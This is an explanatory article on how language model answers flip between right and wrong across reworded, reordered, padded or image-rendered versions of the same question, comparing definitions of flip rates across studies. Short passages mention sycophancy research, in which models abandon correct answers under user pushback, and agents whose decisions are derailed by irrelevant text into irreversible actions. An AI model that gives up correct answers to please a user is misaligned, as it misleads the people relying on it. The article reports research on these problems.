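# Consistency of AI model answers across equivalent inputs: how right and wrong answers flip, and how flips relate to accuracy and model size

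## Equivalent inputs and the four outcomes of asking twice

A large language model is consistent if it gives the same answer to inputs that should receive the same answer. Such a model is a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to reply to the text it receives. Researchers usually grade these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and report accuracy, the share of questions the model gets right. They normally ask each question only once, in a single wording. When they reword the questions and ask again, some of the model's answers change, including some that were right.

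When a model answers two equivalent inputs, there are four possible outcomes: right both times, wrong both times, right then wrong (a correct-to-wrong transition), or wrong then right (a wrong-to-right transition). Researchers often call either transition a flip. They agree that flips happen but disagree about what they mean. One view is that flips are a defect hidden by a respectable accuracy score. Another is that they are close calls, which any model of limited accuracy will produce. A third attributes many of them to measurement problems, such as rewordings that inadvertently changed the question or graders that rejected a right answer because of its format. Comparing these views requires a clear definition of which inputs are equivalent. It also requires checking what each paper means by "flip rate", because the term is used for several different quantities.

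### When two inputs should receive the same answer

Equivalent inputs are inputs that should receive the same answer, and each one is called a variant. The simplest variants are rewordings. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) had models complete "Homeland premiered on" and "Homeland originally aired on". The television series has one original network, so a model should name the same network in both cases.

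The order of the options in a multiple-choice question normally carries no information, so reordering them also produces equivalent variants. Suppose a question asks for the largest planet and lists Mars, Jupiter, Venus and Earth as options A to D. If each option moves up one place and Mars goes to the bottom, Jupiter becomes option A, and a model that answered B should now answer A. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) tested every question in all such rotations. They translated each chosen letter back into the option's content before comparing answers, since otherwise a perfectly stable model would look inconsistent.

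The same question can also arrive as text or as a picture of text. For example, a model might receive the equations A + B = 7 and A − B = 1 either as typed characters or as an image. In *Same Content, Different Answers*, van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on text, image and mixed versions of the same questions. The comparison is fair only if the model can read the picture, so they had each model transcribe the image first. Their main comparison included only the questions that the model had transcribed without error.

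Two inputs are less clearly equivalent when one contains extra text that has no bearing on the answer. Suppose a problem says that Jessica is six years older than Claire, that Claire will be 20 in two years, and asks how old Jessica is now. The answer is 24, and it stays 24 if the problem also mentions that twenty years ago Claire's father was three times Jessica's age. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, cites this pair as a case where a model solves the original and fails on the longer version. The example comes from *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which built a set of school maths problems containing irrelevant sentences and found that accuracy dropped dramatically.

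The extra sentence implies that the father was 12 at the time and 14 when Claire was born. It doesn't change the answer, but it makes the problem longer and odder, and a person might stumble on it too. Two inputs can therefore share a right answer without being equally hard. Rotating four planets barely changes a question's difficulty, but adding a distracting sentence may well raise it. A flip after adding such a sentence is better evidence that the model is distractible than that its answers depend on wording.

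Equivalence also depends on the task, as examples from *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) show. When the task is to judge whether a message to an airline is positive or negative, replacing the destination "Cuba" with "Canada" should not change the answer. When the task is to judge whether two questions about the population of England are duplicates, replacing "England" with "Turkey" in only one of them changes the right answer, because the questions are then about different countries. Replacing the name in both questions leaves the right answer unchanged. The airline example also shows that equivalent inputs can differ in meaning, since the two messages name different destinations but have the same tone.

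Reordering a question's options occasionally changes its meaning. For example, "all of the above" makes no sense as the first option. In a sample of 1,140 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark spanning 57 subjects, Hanna and Feng found 78 with an option that refers to other options. That option was the right answer in 41 of them, and in 37 of those 41 it came last, at D.

When a question has several right answers, a model can answer two equivalent versions differently and be right both times. Asked in two ways for a country that borders Greece, for example, it may say Albania and then Bulgaria. Elazar and colleagues therefore left relations with several right answers out of their consistency measure. They also accepted quasi-paraphrases, the linguists' term for phrases that mean the same for practical purposes but aren't strictly interchangeable.

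Variants written by a language model need to be checked for equivalence. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, had one model write paraphrases and discarded those that shared too many words with the original. The same model then judged whether each remaining paraphrase asked for exactly the same information, and a separate program tested whether the two versions logically implied each other. Human annotators who looked at about 1,250 of these pairs agreed in 92 to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset. This procedure is careful by the field's standards, but a few pairs in a hundred may still not be quite the same question.

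### Where the idea and the word "flip" came from

Software engineers have long tested programs without knowing the correct output by changing the input in a way that should not affect the output, then checking that the output stays the same. Ribeiro and colleagues applied this technique, called metamorphic testing, to language software in a toolkit named CheckList. Their invariance test changes an input in a way that preserves the right answer and counts how often the prediction changes, so it needs no answer key. For example, switching place names changed the predictions of five sentiment classifiers in 6.4% to 20.8% of test cases.

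A year later, Elazar and colleagues applied the idea to facts. Their collection, ParaRel, holds 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as where a person was born or which network aired a series. Their definition of consistency "does not require the answers to be factually correct", and they measured correctness separately. Both measures are necessary because a trivial program that answers every question about a relation with the most common answer in the data is perfectly consistent but 23.1% accurate. The language model BERT-large scored 61.1% on consistency and 48.1% on accuracy.

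The word "flip" is also used in image recognition. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) showed classifiers sequences of frames in which a picture tilted, brightened or moved sideways in tiny steps. For most of these sequences, their "flip probability" is the share of pairs of neighbouring frames that receive different labels, whether the labels are right or wrong. Their "flip rate" is that probability divided by the flip probability of AlexNet, an older network used as a baseline.

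*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes flips by direction. A negative flip is an image that the old model classifies correctly and the new one classifies wrongly, and a positive flip is the reverse. The paper's example is the owner of a photo collection whose new and better software mislabels pictures that the old version labeled correctly. Negative flips can occur whether accuracy improves or stays the same. Two networks of the same design, trained on the same images from different random starting points, both reached 78.3% accuracy but differed on 10.4% of the images.

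*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) applied the term to language models and counted changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right together. The paper studied compression, mainly quantization, which stores the numbers inside a model with fewer bits to reduce the computing resources it needs. Across six quantization schemes and seven benchmarks, accuracy stayed within 2% of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Roughly equal numbers flipped in each direction, mostly on questions where the model gave its top two options nearly equal probability.

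CheckList and ParaRel change the input and keep the model fixed, while studies of model updates and compression do the reverse. Both kinds of study use the same table of four outcomes, with "old model" and "new model" replacing "first variant" and "second variant", but the same outcome can be good in one study and bad in another. People update a model to get wrong-to-right transitions, whereas Dutta and colleagues count transitions in either direction against a compressed model, because it ought to behave like the original.

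More recently, researchers have also applied the word to conversations in which the user objects to an answer and the model replies again. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, point out that a single flip rate for these conversations combines cases where the model corrects a mistake with cases where it gives in despite being right. They compare each exchange with a matched control that lacks the user's objection.

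### The same input again, or an equivalent one

Psychometrics, the science of measuring people's abilities and traits with tests, has two standard ways of checking that a test gives stable results. Test-retest reliability is the stability of scores when the same person takes the same test again. Parallel-forms reliability is the agreement between different versions of a test that should measure the same thing. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025) applies both to language models. Running the identical prompt again is a retest, and an equivalent rewording of the prompt is a parallel form.

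When people are tested twice, their memory of the first test can affect the second. *Replicate Me if You Can*, a psychology paper on reading, uses different texts in its second session because people who reread a text remember it, which can alter their eye movements and comprehension. A language model that starts each conversation afresh carries nothing over from the first run, so its retest doesn't have this problem.

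A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each word, and at temperature 0 the model should always choose the most likely one. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) says researchers must retest even then. Rounding in the computer's arithmetic can vary between runs, and a provider may update the model without notice. The noise floor is the amount of flipping that occurs when the identical input is rerun. Researchers need to measure it before they can tell how many of the flips between two wordings are due to the wording.

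*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the two kinds of reliability side by side for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. It uses "consistency" only for repeated runs of the same task and calls stability under rewording "prompt robustness". For example, an agent should respond the same way to "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan".

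Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, offered models a choice between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. From many such choices they estimated the sure amount each model treated as equal to the gamble. For Claude Opus 5, that amount had a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens over repeated runs of the same prompt (retest). It shifted by 1.46 tokens depending on whether the eleven sure amounts came in one conversation or in separate ones (parallel form). Subtracting one figure from the other would be meaningless because the first is a standard deviation and the second is a largest difference.

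Mikaelson and colleagues also say unusually explicitly that stability exists only relative to a list of changes that shouldn't matter. Their list includes 31 added sentences, one of which says that a financial adviser will review the answer. It is debatable whether a genuine taste for risk should be unaffected by that sentence, since many people choose more cautiously when someone will review their work.

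### The table and what one can compute from it

Take 1,000 questions and put each to a model in two equivalent variants. Suppose the results come out as follows.

| | Second variant right | Second variant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **First variant right** | a = 720 | b = 80 (correct-to-wrong) |
| **First variant wrong** | c = 70 (wrong-to-right) | d = 130 (wrong both times) |

Of the 130 questions in the last cell, the model gave the same wrong answer twice on s = 80 and two different wrong answers on t = 50. The usual measures are below, where N = 1,000 is the total number of questions.

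| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the first variant | (a + b) / N | 80% |
| Accuracy on the second variant | (a + c) / N | 79% |
| Net change | (c − b) / N | −1 point |
| Flip rate | (b + c) / N | 15% |
| Conditional flip rate, initially correct answers | b / (a + b) | 10% |
| Conditional flip rate, initially wrong answers | c / (c + d) | 35% |
| Agreement in correctness | (a + d) / N | 85% |
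| Answer agreement | (a + s) / N | 80% |
| All-variants accuracy | a / N | 72% |
| Any-variant accuracy | (a + b + c) / N | 87% |

The noise floor has the same formula as the flip rate, (b + c) / N, applied to two runs of the identical input.

Unlike the other measures, the margin is computed from a single run. It is the difference between the probabilities a model gives its two most likely answers, p₁ − p₂. If a model puts 45% on option B and 40% on option C, the margin is 5 percentage points. Computing it requires the model's probabilities, which companies that sell access to models do not always provide in full.

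Accuracy falls only from 80% to 79% in this example because 70 gains nearly cancel 80 losses. (A statistical test is needed to judge whether the difference between 80 and 70 is more than chance.) The same two accuracies could occur with flip rates as low as 1% or as high as 41%. The flip rate would be 1% if ten questions had gone from right to wrong and nothing else had changed. It would be 41% if the model had never missed the same question twice, with 210 questions going from right to wrong and 200 from wrong to right.

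Given the flip rate F and the net change Δ, though, readers can calculate b as (F − Δ) / 2 of all questions and c as (F + Δ) / 2. Here, b is (15 + 1) / 2 = 8% and c is (15 − 1) / 2 = 7%. If a paper reports both accuracies and the flip rate, readers can therefore rebuild the whole table, except for how the 130 split into same and different wrong answers.

Some measures that sound like consistency don't count flips. Rabanser and colleagues define prompt robustness as the accuracy on reworded prompts divided by the accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. On the 1,000 questions, it is 79 / 80, or about 0.99, even though there are 150 flips.

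Their measure for repeated runs is better. For each task, they take the share p of runs that succeed, compute (2p − 1)², and average over tasks. A task scores 1 if its runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if half of them succeed. With two runs per task, the average is the share of tasks where both runs succeed or both fail, which would be 0.85 in the example.

### Shares of all questions and conditional rates

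The 15% flip rate is a share of all 1,000 questions. The conditional rates are shares of smaller groups. Of the 800 answers that started right, 80 flipped (10%), and of the 200 that started wrong, 70 flipped (35%). Weighting each conditional rate by its group's share of the questions gives the overall rate: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 35% = 15%.

The 10% rate applies to someone who has just received a correct answer and wonders whether a different wording would have lost it, while the 15% rate measures how much of a benchmark is unstable. Comparing the conditional rates with each other can mislead. Wrong answers are three and a half times as likely to flip as right ones, but there are only a quarter as many of them, so more right answers are lost than gained.

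*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) examines how two small models, Qwen and Llama, respond to pushback from the user. It defines "flip rate" as the probability that the second answer is wrong given that the first was right, and "recovery rate" as the probability that the second is right given that the first was wrong. The flip rates were 41.8% and 43.1%, and the recovery rates were 12.5% and 14.0%. Pushback was therefore more than three times as likely to turn a right answer wrong as to turn a wrong answer right. The net change in accuracy also depends on how often the models were right at first. With the same rates, a model that was nearly always wrong at first would become more accurate.

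Yan and colleagues define the negative flip rate as b / N, which is 8% in the example. Since a model with few errors has little room for negative flips, they also report a relative rate, which divides the negative flip rate by the product of the old model's accuracy and the new model's error rate. That product is the negative flip rate expected if the two models' errors were independent. Here it is 0.80 × 0.21 = 16.8%, so the relative rate is 8 / 16.8, or about 0.48. The model therefore loses right answers about half as often as it would if its second answer were independent of its first. For two training runs of the same image classifier, they found a negative flip rate of 6.44% and a relative rate of about 30%.

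### Same answer, or merely the same mark

Agreement in correctness is 85% in the example and answer agreement is 80%. The 5 points between them are the 50 questions with two different wrong answers. A grader who records only right or wrong sees no change there, while a user who asked both questions would see two conflicting replies. On a yes-or-no question the two measures coincide, because there is only one way to be wrong. (They can also come apart at the other end: where a question has several right answers, two right replies may differ, and the formula for answer agreement above assumes that they do not.)

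Answer agreement can be measured without an answer key, which is useful because some questions have none. Lin recounts a study of moral dilemmas in which relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the preferences that earlier work had attributed to the models. Because these dilemmas have no answer key, a reversal can be counted only as a changed answer, not as a correct-to-wrong transition.

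Many studies that do have an answer key leave changes from one wrong answer to another out of their flip rates. Dutta and colleagues give two reasons. When models write their answers freely, two models rarely produce exactly the same words, so nearly every question that both got wrong would count as a change and inflate the flip rate. On multiple-choice tasks, they suggest, users may care less about such changes. Including wrong-to-wrong changes on multiple-choice benchmarks would raise their flip figures by 20 to 40%, with increases of 19% on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, and 43% on MMLU. They call this fuller count "AllFlips". In the 1,000-question example, it is 200 instead of 150, an increase of a third.

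The technical reason is weaker for mathematics, where one can compare the final numbers and ignore the working, as Faghih and colleagues do. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) object to the appeal to what users care about. In *MUSCLE*, a study of updates to language models, they argue that people learn to cope with a model's habitual mistakes, and that replacing an old mistake with a new one makes that harder. Their extended negative flip rate therefore covers every question where the new answer is wrong and differs from the old one, which is b + t, or 13% in the example.

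Wrong-to-wrong changes can be left out when measuring how many right answers a user stands to lose, but they matter when measuring whether a model's answers depend on wording. A switch from one wrong answer to another is as good evidence of that dependence as any other change, and such switches may be common. Elazar and colleagues found that BERT-large was 65.2% consistent on facts it got right in at least one wording and 48.1% consistent on facts it never got right, so leaving out wrong-to-wrong changes removes the least consistent part of the data.

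### More than two variants

Many studies use more than two variants, so they need to define what counts as a changed answer. Suppose a model picks Jupiter in three rotations of the planet question and Mars in the fourth. Hanna and Feng would count the question as flipped, because the model did not pick the same planet every time. Elazar and colleagues compare all pairs of variants. Three of the six pairs agree, so the question would score one half.

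This is why the stricter figures look high next to a two-variant flip rate. In tests by Hanna and Feng, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, had 59.1% accuracy on MMLU and a flip rate of 54.7%. This means that on more than half of the questions, at least one ordering out of the full set gave a different result. A single reordering may change fewer than half of the model's answers.

Faghih and colleagues use a mild and a strict measure of disagreement. The mild one, the mismatch rate, is the share of questions where the original wording and the majority of all wordings lead to different results; it reached 23%. The strict one, the "non-determinism" rate, is the share where any two wordings disagree; it reached 47%. The name can mislead, because they ran the models at settings meant to remove randomness. The definition of disagreement also depends on the type of question. For factual questions,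 they compare marks of correct, incorrect and not attempted, so two different wrong names count as agreement, but a wrong name and an "I don't know" do not. For mathematics questions, they compare the numbers.

All-variants and any-variant accuracy depend even more clearly on the number of variants. Adding a wording can only lower or leave unchanged the share of questions a model answers correctly every time, and can only raise or leave unchanged the share it answers correctly at least once. With two variants, the gap between these two accuracies equals the flip rate, 87 − 72 = 15 points. Elazar and colleagues used almost nine patterns per relation on average and found that BERT-large was right on every pattern for 29.5% of facts and on at least one pattern for 65.7%.

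Even a few variants can produce a wide gap. Van Sprang and colleagues tested Phi-4 on open-ended maths problems, where guessing hardly helps. The model solved 85.9% of questions in at least one of three formats, but only 36.7% in all three. The researchers also divide the number of questions solved in some but not all formats by the number solved in at least one. In the 1,000-question example, that would be 150 / 870, or 17%.

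### One set of answers, many flip rates

The next table applies the definitions to the same 1,000 questions. When a study compares two models, the first variant stands for the old or uncompressed model. The example has only two variants, even where a study uses several.

| Source and term | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Dietterich, "flip probability" | any change of answer, as a share of all comparisons | 20% |
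| Yan and colleagues, "negative flip rate" | correct-to-wrong, as a share of all questions | 8% |
| Dutta and colleagues, "flips" | both transitions, as a share of all questions | 15% |
| Echterhoff and colleagues, extended negative flip rate | second answer wrong and different from the first | 13% |
| Hanna and Feng, "flip rate" | any change of chosen option | 20% |
| Faghih and colleagues, "prediction flip rate" | each transition, as a share of the answers that started right or wrong | 10% and 35% |
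| *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, "flip rate" | correct-to-wrong, as a share of the answers that started right | 10% |

Some of these figures can be converted into one another. Multiplying a conditional rate by the share of answers it starts from gives a share of all questions, so a 10% rate that applies to 80% of answers is 8% of all questions. But a 20% rate that includes changes between wrong answers cannot be converted into the 15% rate that excludes them without the individual answers.

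## The view that inconsistency is a defect which accuracy hides

In the example of 1,000 questions, accuracy fell by one point while 150 answers changed between right and wrong. Researchers who treat inconsistency as a defect start from the fact that a model's accuracy can stay nearly the same even when many of its individual answers change.

In *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy*, Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) use "generalization" to mean keeping the same behaviour when the same request comes in a different form, rather than the usual machine learning sense of doing well on material outside the training data. They regard high benchmark accuracy as necessary for this but not sufficient, because failures on some variants can offset successes on others and leave the score unchanged.

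### Who bears the losses

Answers that flip from wrong to right don't make up for answers that flip from right to wrong, because the two kinds of flip happen on different questions and often affect different people. Suppose one person asks a model whether it is safe to take two medicines together and gets a right answer, while a second person words the same question differently and gets a wrong one. If the opposite happens on another question, the two wordings have the same accuracy, but the second person still has a wrong answer about the medicines.

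It is less clear how inconsistency harms someone who asks a single question once. If a model is right 80% of the time on every wording, that person has an 80% chance of a right answer whether the errors always fall on the same questions or change with the wording. Inconsistency causes harm when people use one answer to predict another. Suppose a company tests a chatbot on its 200 most common customer questions, finds ten wrong answers and writes set replies for those ten questions. This works only if the chatbot still answers the other 190 correctly when customers ask them in their own words.

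Faghih and colleagues add a concern about fairness. People word their questions differently depending on their fluency, dialect and cultural background, so a model that is sensitive to wording may serve some groups worse than others. They raise this as a possibility and don't test it. (Their own rewordings all come from a language model, which presumably writes more fluently than many users do.)

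Omar and colleagues' own measurements provide little evidence about lost right answers, because the researchers compared each new response with the original one without marking either as right or wrong. They gave eleven models 16 prompts from each of six datasets and varied the politeness, spacing, punctuation, length and sentence form. One of their measures, BLEU, counts shared sequences of words, and another, BERTScore, compares meaning. On scales from 0 (no change) to 1 (the largest possible change), GPT-5.4 scored 0.41 on BLEU and 0.056 on BERTScore. Most of the change was therefore probably in the phrasing, and Omar and colleagues note that BLEU may pick up harmless paraphrase.

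### Rewording the question

Faghih and colleagues did mark the answers. They tested 13 models, nine open ones from the Llama and Qwen families and four from OpenAI. They drew random samples of 1,129 questions from SimpleQA (short factual questions), 511 from TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions), 989 from GSM8K (school maths problems) and 152 from MATH-500 (harder maths problems).

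The paraphrases were meant to be ordinary rewordings, not ones designed to trip a model up. GPT-4.1-mini wrote them, each time with a hint about either structure, such as reordering the clauses or swapping in safe synonyms, or tone, such as formal, casual or inquisitive. A paraphrase was kept only if the words it shared with the original made up less than 80% of the shorter text, and if it then passed the two checks of meaning described earlier. On GSM8K, this left an average of 8.4 paraphrases per question.

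Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K analysis using only paraphrases that a second judge, GPT-5, also accepted. The share of questions on which the original answer and the majority answer differed fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. For Llama-3 8B, a much weaker model, it fell only from 13.7% to 13.1%. Faulty paraphrases may explain a third to a half of the small rates in strong models, but very little of the large rates in weak ones.

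All the models ran with deterministic decoding, so random sampling can't have changed an answer, although small rounding differences between runs might have. Four language models graded the factual answers, and a grade counted only if at least three agreed, including both OpenAI graders. For maths, forms such as 0.25 and 1/4 counted as equal.

Average accuracy over all wordings was usually within 5 points of the accuracy on the original wording, and the largest gap was 7.3 points. Yet up to 23% of questions changed label between the original wording and the majority answer, and up to 47% had conflicting labels across their wordings.

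Losses and gains cancel most clearly for Qwen3 1.7B on TruthfulQA. The published rates imply that the model answered 65 of 385 questions correctly in the original wording, and that its majority answer was also correct on 65. Only 43 questions were in both groups, so the model lost 22 right answers and gained 22 others. On GSM8K, majority voting raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by 1.5 points, although the model lost 52 of its 749 right answers.

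The next table gives the flip rates in each direction for a strong and a weak model. The second variant is the majority answer over all wordings, and "wrong" includes declining to answer. The first two rates are conditional, and the last column combines them into a share of all questions.

| Model and benchmark | Original accuracy | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right | Net change (points) | Questions whose label changed | Questions that changed between right and wrong |
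|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3% | 11.3% | 7.2% | +0.1 | 13.9% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 5.8% | 13.5% | −1.2 | 9.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 94.0% | 1.9% | 22.4% | −0.4 | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| GPT-4.1, MATH-500 | 94.4% | 4.4% | 12.5% | −3.5 | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, SimpleQA | 1.1% | 72.7% | 0.3% | −0.5 | 21.8% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, TruthfulQA | 16.9% | 33.8% | 6.9% | 0.0 | 23.1% | 11.4% |
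| Qwen3 1.7B, GSM8K | 83.1% | 7.9% | 28.7% | −1.7 | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, MATH-500 | 80.7% | 10.1% | 19.2% | −4.4 | 11.9% | 11.9% |

The last two columns differ on the factual benchmarks because a switch between a wrong answer and "I don't know" counts there as a change of label. On SimpleQA, Qwen3 1.7B's label changed on 224 of 1,026 questions, but only 11 of those changes involved a right answer, since its accuracy was just 1.1%. The other 213 were switches between a wrong answer and "I don't know". They are not flips in correctness, but they still matter to a user because a confident error is worse than an admission of ignorance.

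The same caution applies to the headline figures. Qwen3 1.7B changed label on 23% of TruthfulQA questions, but it switched between right and wrong on only about half of those. Qwen3 0.6B did switch between right and wrong on 23% of the MATH-500 questions, but that rate comes from 30 of 129 questions and from the smallest model in the study.

The 47% figure appears three times, for three small Qwen3 models on SimpleQA, TruthfulQA and GSM8K. The GSM8K figure is the least certain, because the share of questions that this model answers correctly in every wording is 22.2% in one of the paper's tables and 46.1% in another.

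A majority vote smooths over single failures, so it can make a model look more consistent than it is for a user who types only one wording. Faghih and colleagues therefore estimate how often two randomly chosen wordings of one question receive different labels. For GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, this happens about 8% of the time, more than twice the 3.1% rate at which the original answer differs from the majority.

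Averaging accuracy over all wordings, instead of scoring only the majority answer, weakens the claim that accuracy hides inconsistency, at least for GSM8K. GPT-4.1's majority answers were only 0.4 points less accurate than its original answers, but its average over all wordings was 4.3 points lower. All 13 models lost between 3.3 and 6.4 points on this average. More answers flipped from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and anyone who measured accuracy on the paraphrases would have noticed the drop. On SimpleQA, the flips came much closer to cancelling out, and the average moved by at most 2.4 points.

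A steady loss of accuracy on reworded problems could mean that the models had seen the original wording in training and partly memorised it. Faghih and colleagues reply that memorisation cannot fully explain the loss, because models also get some questions right in a new wording after failing on the original. This reply is stronger for the factual benchmarks than for GSM8K, where answers mostly flip from right to wrong.

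GPT-4.1-mini, which wrote the paraphrases, was also one of the 13 models. It had the lowest mismatch rate of the four OpenAI models on every benchmark except TruthfulQA. Perhaps a model handles questions better in its own phrasing, but the study did not test this.

### Adding text that has nothing to do with the question

A paraphrase always leaves some doubt about whether the question stayed the same. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) avoided this doubt by leaving the question unchanged and putting meaningless text in front of it. They made the text from pseudo-words, which are random strings of three to eight letters, and removed any that resembled common English words. Each text was 10,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), or about 21,000 characters.

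They tested eight models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU; GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions; Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields; and a checked version of SimpleQA. They used 190 questions from GPQA and 500 from each of the others. Each model answered every question 20 times without the added text and 20 times with it, using each of ten texts twice. The models sampled their answers randomly, so each set of 20 trials gives an estimate of how likely the model is to answer correctly.

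For question i, let Δᵢ be the share of right answers with the added text minus the share without it. Zhang and colleagues define two measures from these differences:

- Instability is the average of |Δᵢ| over all questions, so gains and losses both add to it.
- Worst-tail degradation is the average loss, −Δᵢ, over the 10% of questions that lost most.

If a model goes from 18 right answers out of 20 to 8 on one question, and from 6 to 16 on another, its average change is zero but its instability is 50 percentage points. Neither measure is a flip rate, because a question that goes from 60% to 50% counts as a 10-point change even if no single answer flipped. Two sets of 20 trials also differ somewhat by chance, so Zhang and colleagues subtract an estimate of that chance difference from both measures.

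These are the results on MMLU-Pro, in percentage points except for accuracy:

| Model | Accuracy without added text | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9% | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
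| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4% | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7% | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

GPT-4.1 shows the cancellation best. Its accuracy didn't change, but its chance of a right answer fell by an average of 20 points on the 50 questions with the largest drops. The gibberish had almost no effect on most questions, so the model's instability of 4.3 comes mainly from large changes on a few. The most improved tenth and the most degraded tenth of the questions account for 88.3% of all the change.

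Across the four benchmarks, instability reached 13.6 points and worst-tail degradation reached 53.2, both on GPQA. The instability figure is a poor example of something accuracy hides, because it belongs to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, whose average accuracy on GPQA rose by 8.5 points when the meaningless text was present. The worst-tail figure belongs to Mistral Large 3, whose accuracy fell by only 3 points. GPT-5.5 was the steadiest of the models that ran without reasoning. Its accuracy changed by less than a point on every benchmark, and its worst tenth of questions lost between 4 and 12 points.

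Different models got worse on different questions. The average correlation between two models' changes on MMLU-Pro was 0.00. Zhang and colleagues also compared the lists of each model's most degraded questions using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of questions on both lists by the number on either. It averaged 0.09, against about 0.05 for random lists. With 50 questions on each list, two models would share about eight, compared with five by chance.

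Noise can't explain the lack of overlap. When Zhang and colleagues split each model's trials in half and computed the changes separately, the two halves correlated at between 0.60 and 0.87 on MMLU-Pro. Each model therefore has its own fairly stable set of weak spots. This suggests that the defect lies in the models rather than the benchmark. If badly written questions were responsible, models should tend to fail on the same ones. Ratings of each question's ambiguity also did not predict how much GPT-5.4's performance on it changed. Because weak spots differ between models, a tester can't use one model's list of risky questions to check another.

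The added text is unlike anything a normal user would send, so Zhang and colleagues also tried more natural material on GPT-5.4, including random web pages and a conversation about other questions from the same benchmark. Every kind of text made answers unstable, and the conversation had the largest effect. The different kinds affected some of the same questions, with an average correlation of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro. Even ten tokens of pseudo-words had some effect. The main figures come from models with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, and more reasoning generally reduced both measures, but not to zero.

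Zhang and colleagues worry most about agents. A coding agent may read long files and logs before making one small edit, and most of that text is irrelevant to the edit. If the irrelevant text changes a single decision, the error can spread to later steps or trigger an irreversible action. Their experiments use single questions, so they do not show how instability builds up over many steps.

### Showing the question as a picture

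Another way to vary a question without changing its words is to change the medium. Van Sprang and colleagues built a benchmark called REST to compare text, images and mixtures of the two. They took questions from MMLU, ARC (school science questions) and GSM-Symbolic (maths word problems), and added their own new set of simultaneous equations, which could not have been in any model's training data. To keep the images easy to read, they used high-resolution black type on white and dropped questions that had more than 800 characters or typeset formulas.

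The 15 models gave the same answer in all three forms on from 6.6% of questions (DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny) to 90.7% (GPT-5-mini). These figures exclude questions that a model misread, but including them lowered the scores by at most 1.6 points.

At the bottom of that range, accuracy already shows that the model can't do the task, so the result isn't evidence of a hidden defect. DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny scored between 25% and 30% on MMLU, where each question has four options and blind guessing gives 25%. Three independent guesses among four options would all agree on one question in 16, or 6.25%.

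The Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters is a better example. Its accuracy on the equations was similar in all three forms: 48.0% as text, 46.0% in mixed form and 48.7% as images. But it gave the same answer in all three forms on only 24.7% of the equations. At most 24.7% can have been right in all three, so the model got nearly half of the equations it solved as text wrong in at least one of the other forms. On a multiple-choice test, lucky guesses might explain some of this, but these questions require the model to work out an integer.

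In other REST results, average accuracy does reveal part of the problem, because most models performed worse on images than on text. GPT-4o-mini, for example, scored 84.4% when MMLU questions were presented as text and 77.0% when they were presented as images.

In a harder version, REST+, van Sprang and colleagues redrew each MMLU image in ten ways, with different fonts, resolutions and colours. GPT-5-mini's consistency score fell from 90.7% to 67.6%, though some drop is expected when there are more versions of each question. They also found that consistency was higher where a model's internal representations of a question's text and image were more similar. This fits the idea that inconsistency comes from how a model is built, but a correlation can't establish the cause.

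A picture can also be a poor equivalent of a text, and flips that cancel out then mean less. *BLEnD-Vis* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested everyday cultural knowledge by asking which region a food or custom belongs to. One version named the item in text, and the other showed it in an AI-generated image. PaliGemma2-10B was right on 52.6% of the text questions and 54.4% of the image questions, but on only 37.2% in both forms. It was therefore right on 15.4% only as text and on 17.2% only as images, so 32.6% of the questions flipped while accuracy changed by only 1.8 points.

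The arithmetic is the same as for the equations, but the text and image versions don't carry the same information. An image can contain extra clues to the region, and GPT-4o scored 63.4% on the text and 92.0% on the images. Similar averages with little overlap count as inconsistency only if the inputs are equivalent, so PaliGemma2's flips may resemble those of a student who takes two different exams of about equal difficulty.

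### Consistency, robustness and capability as separate properties

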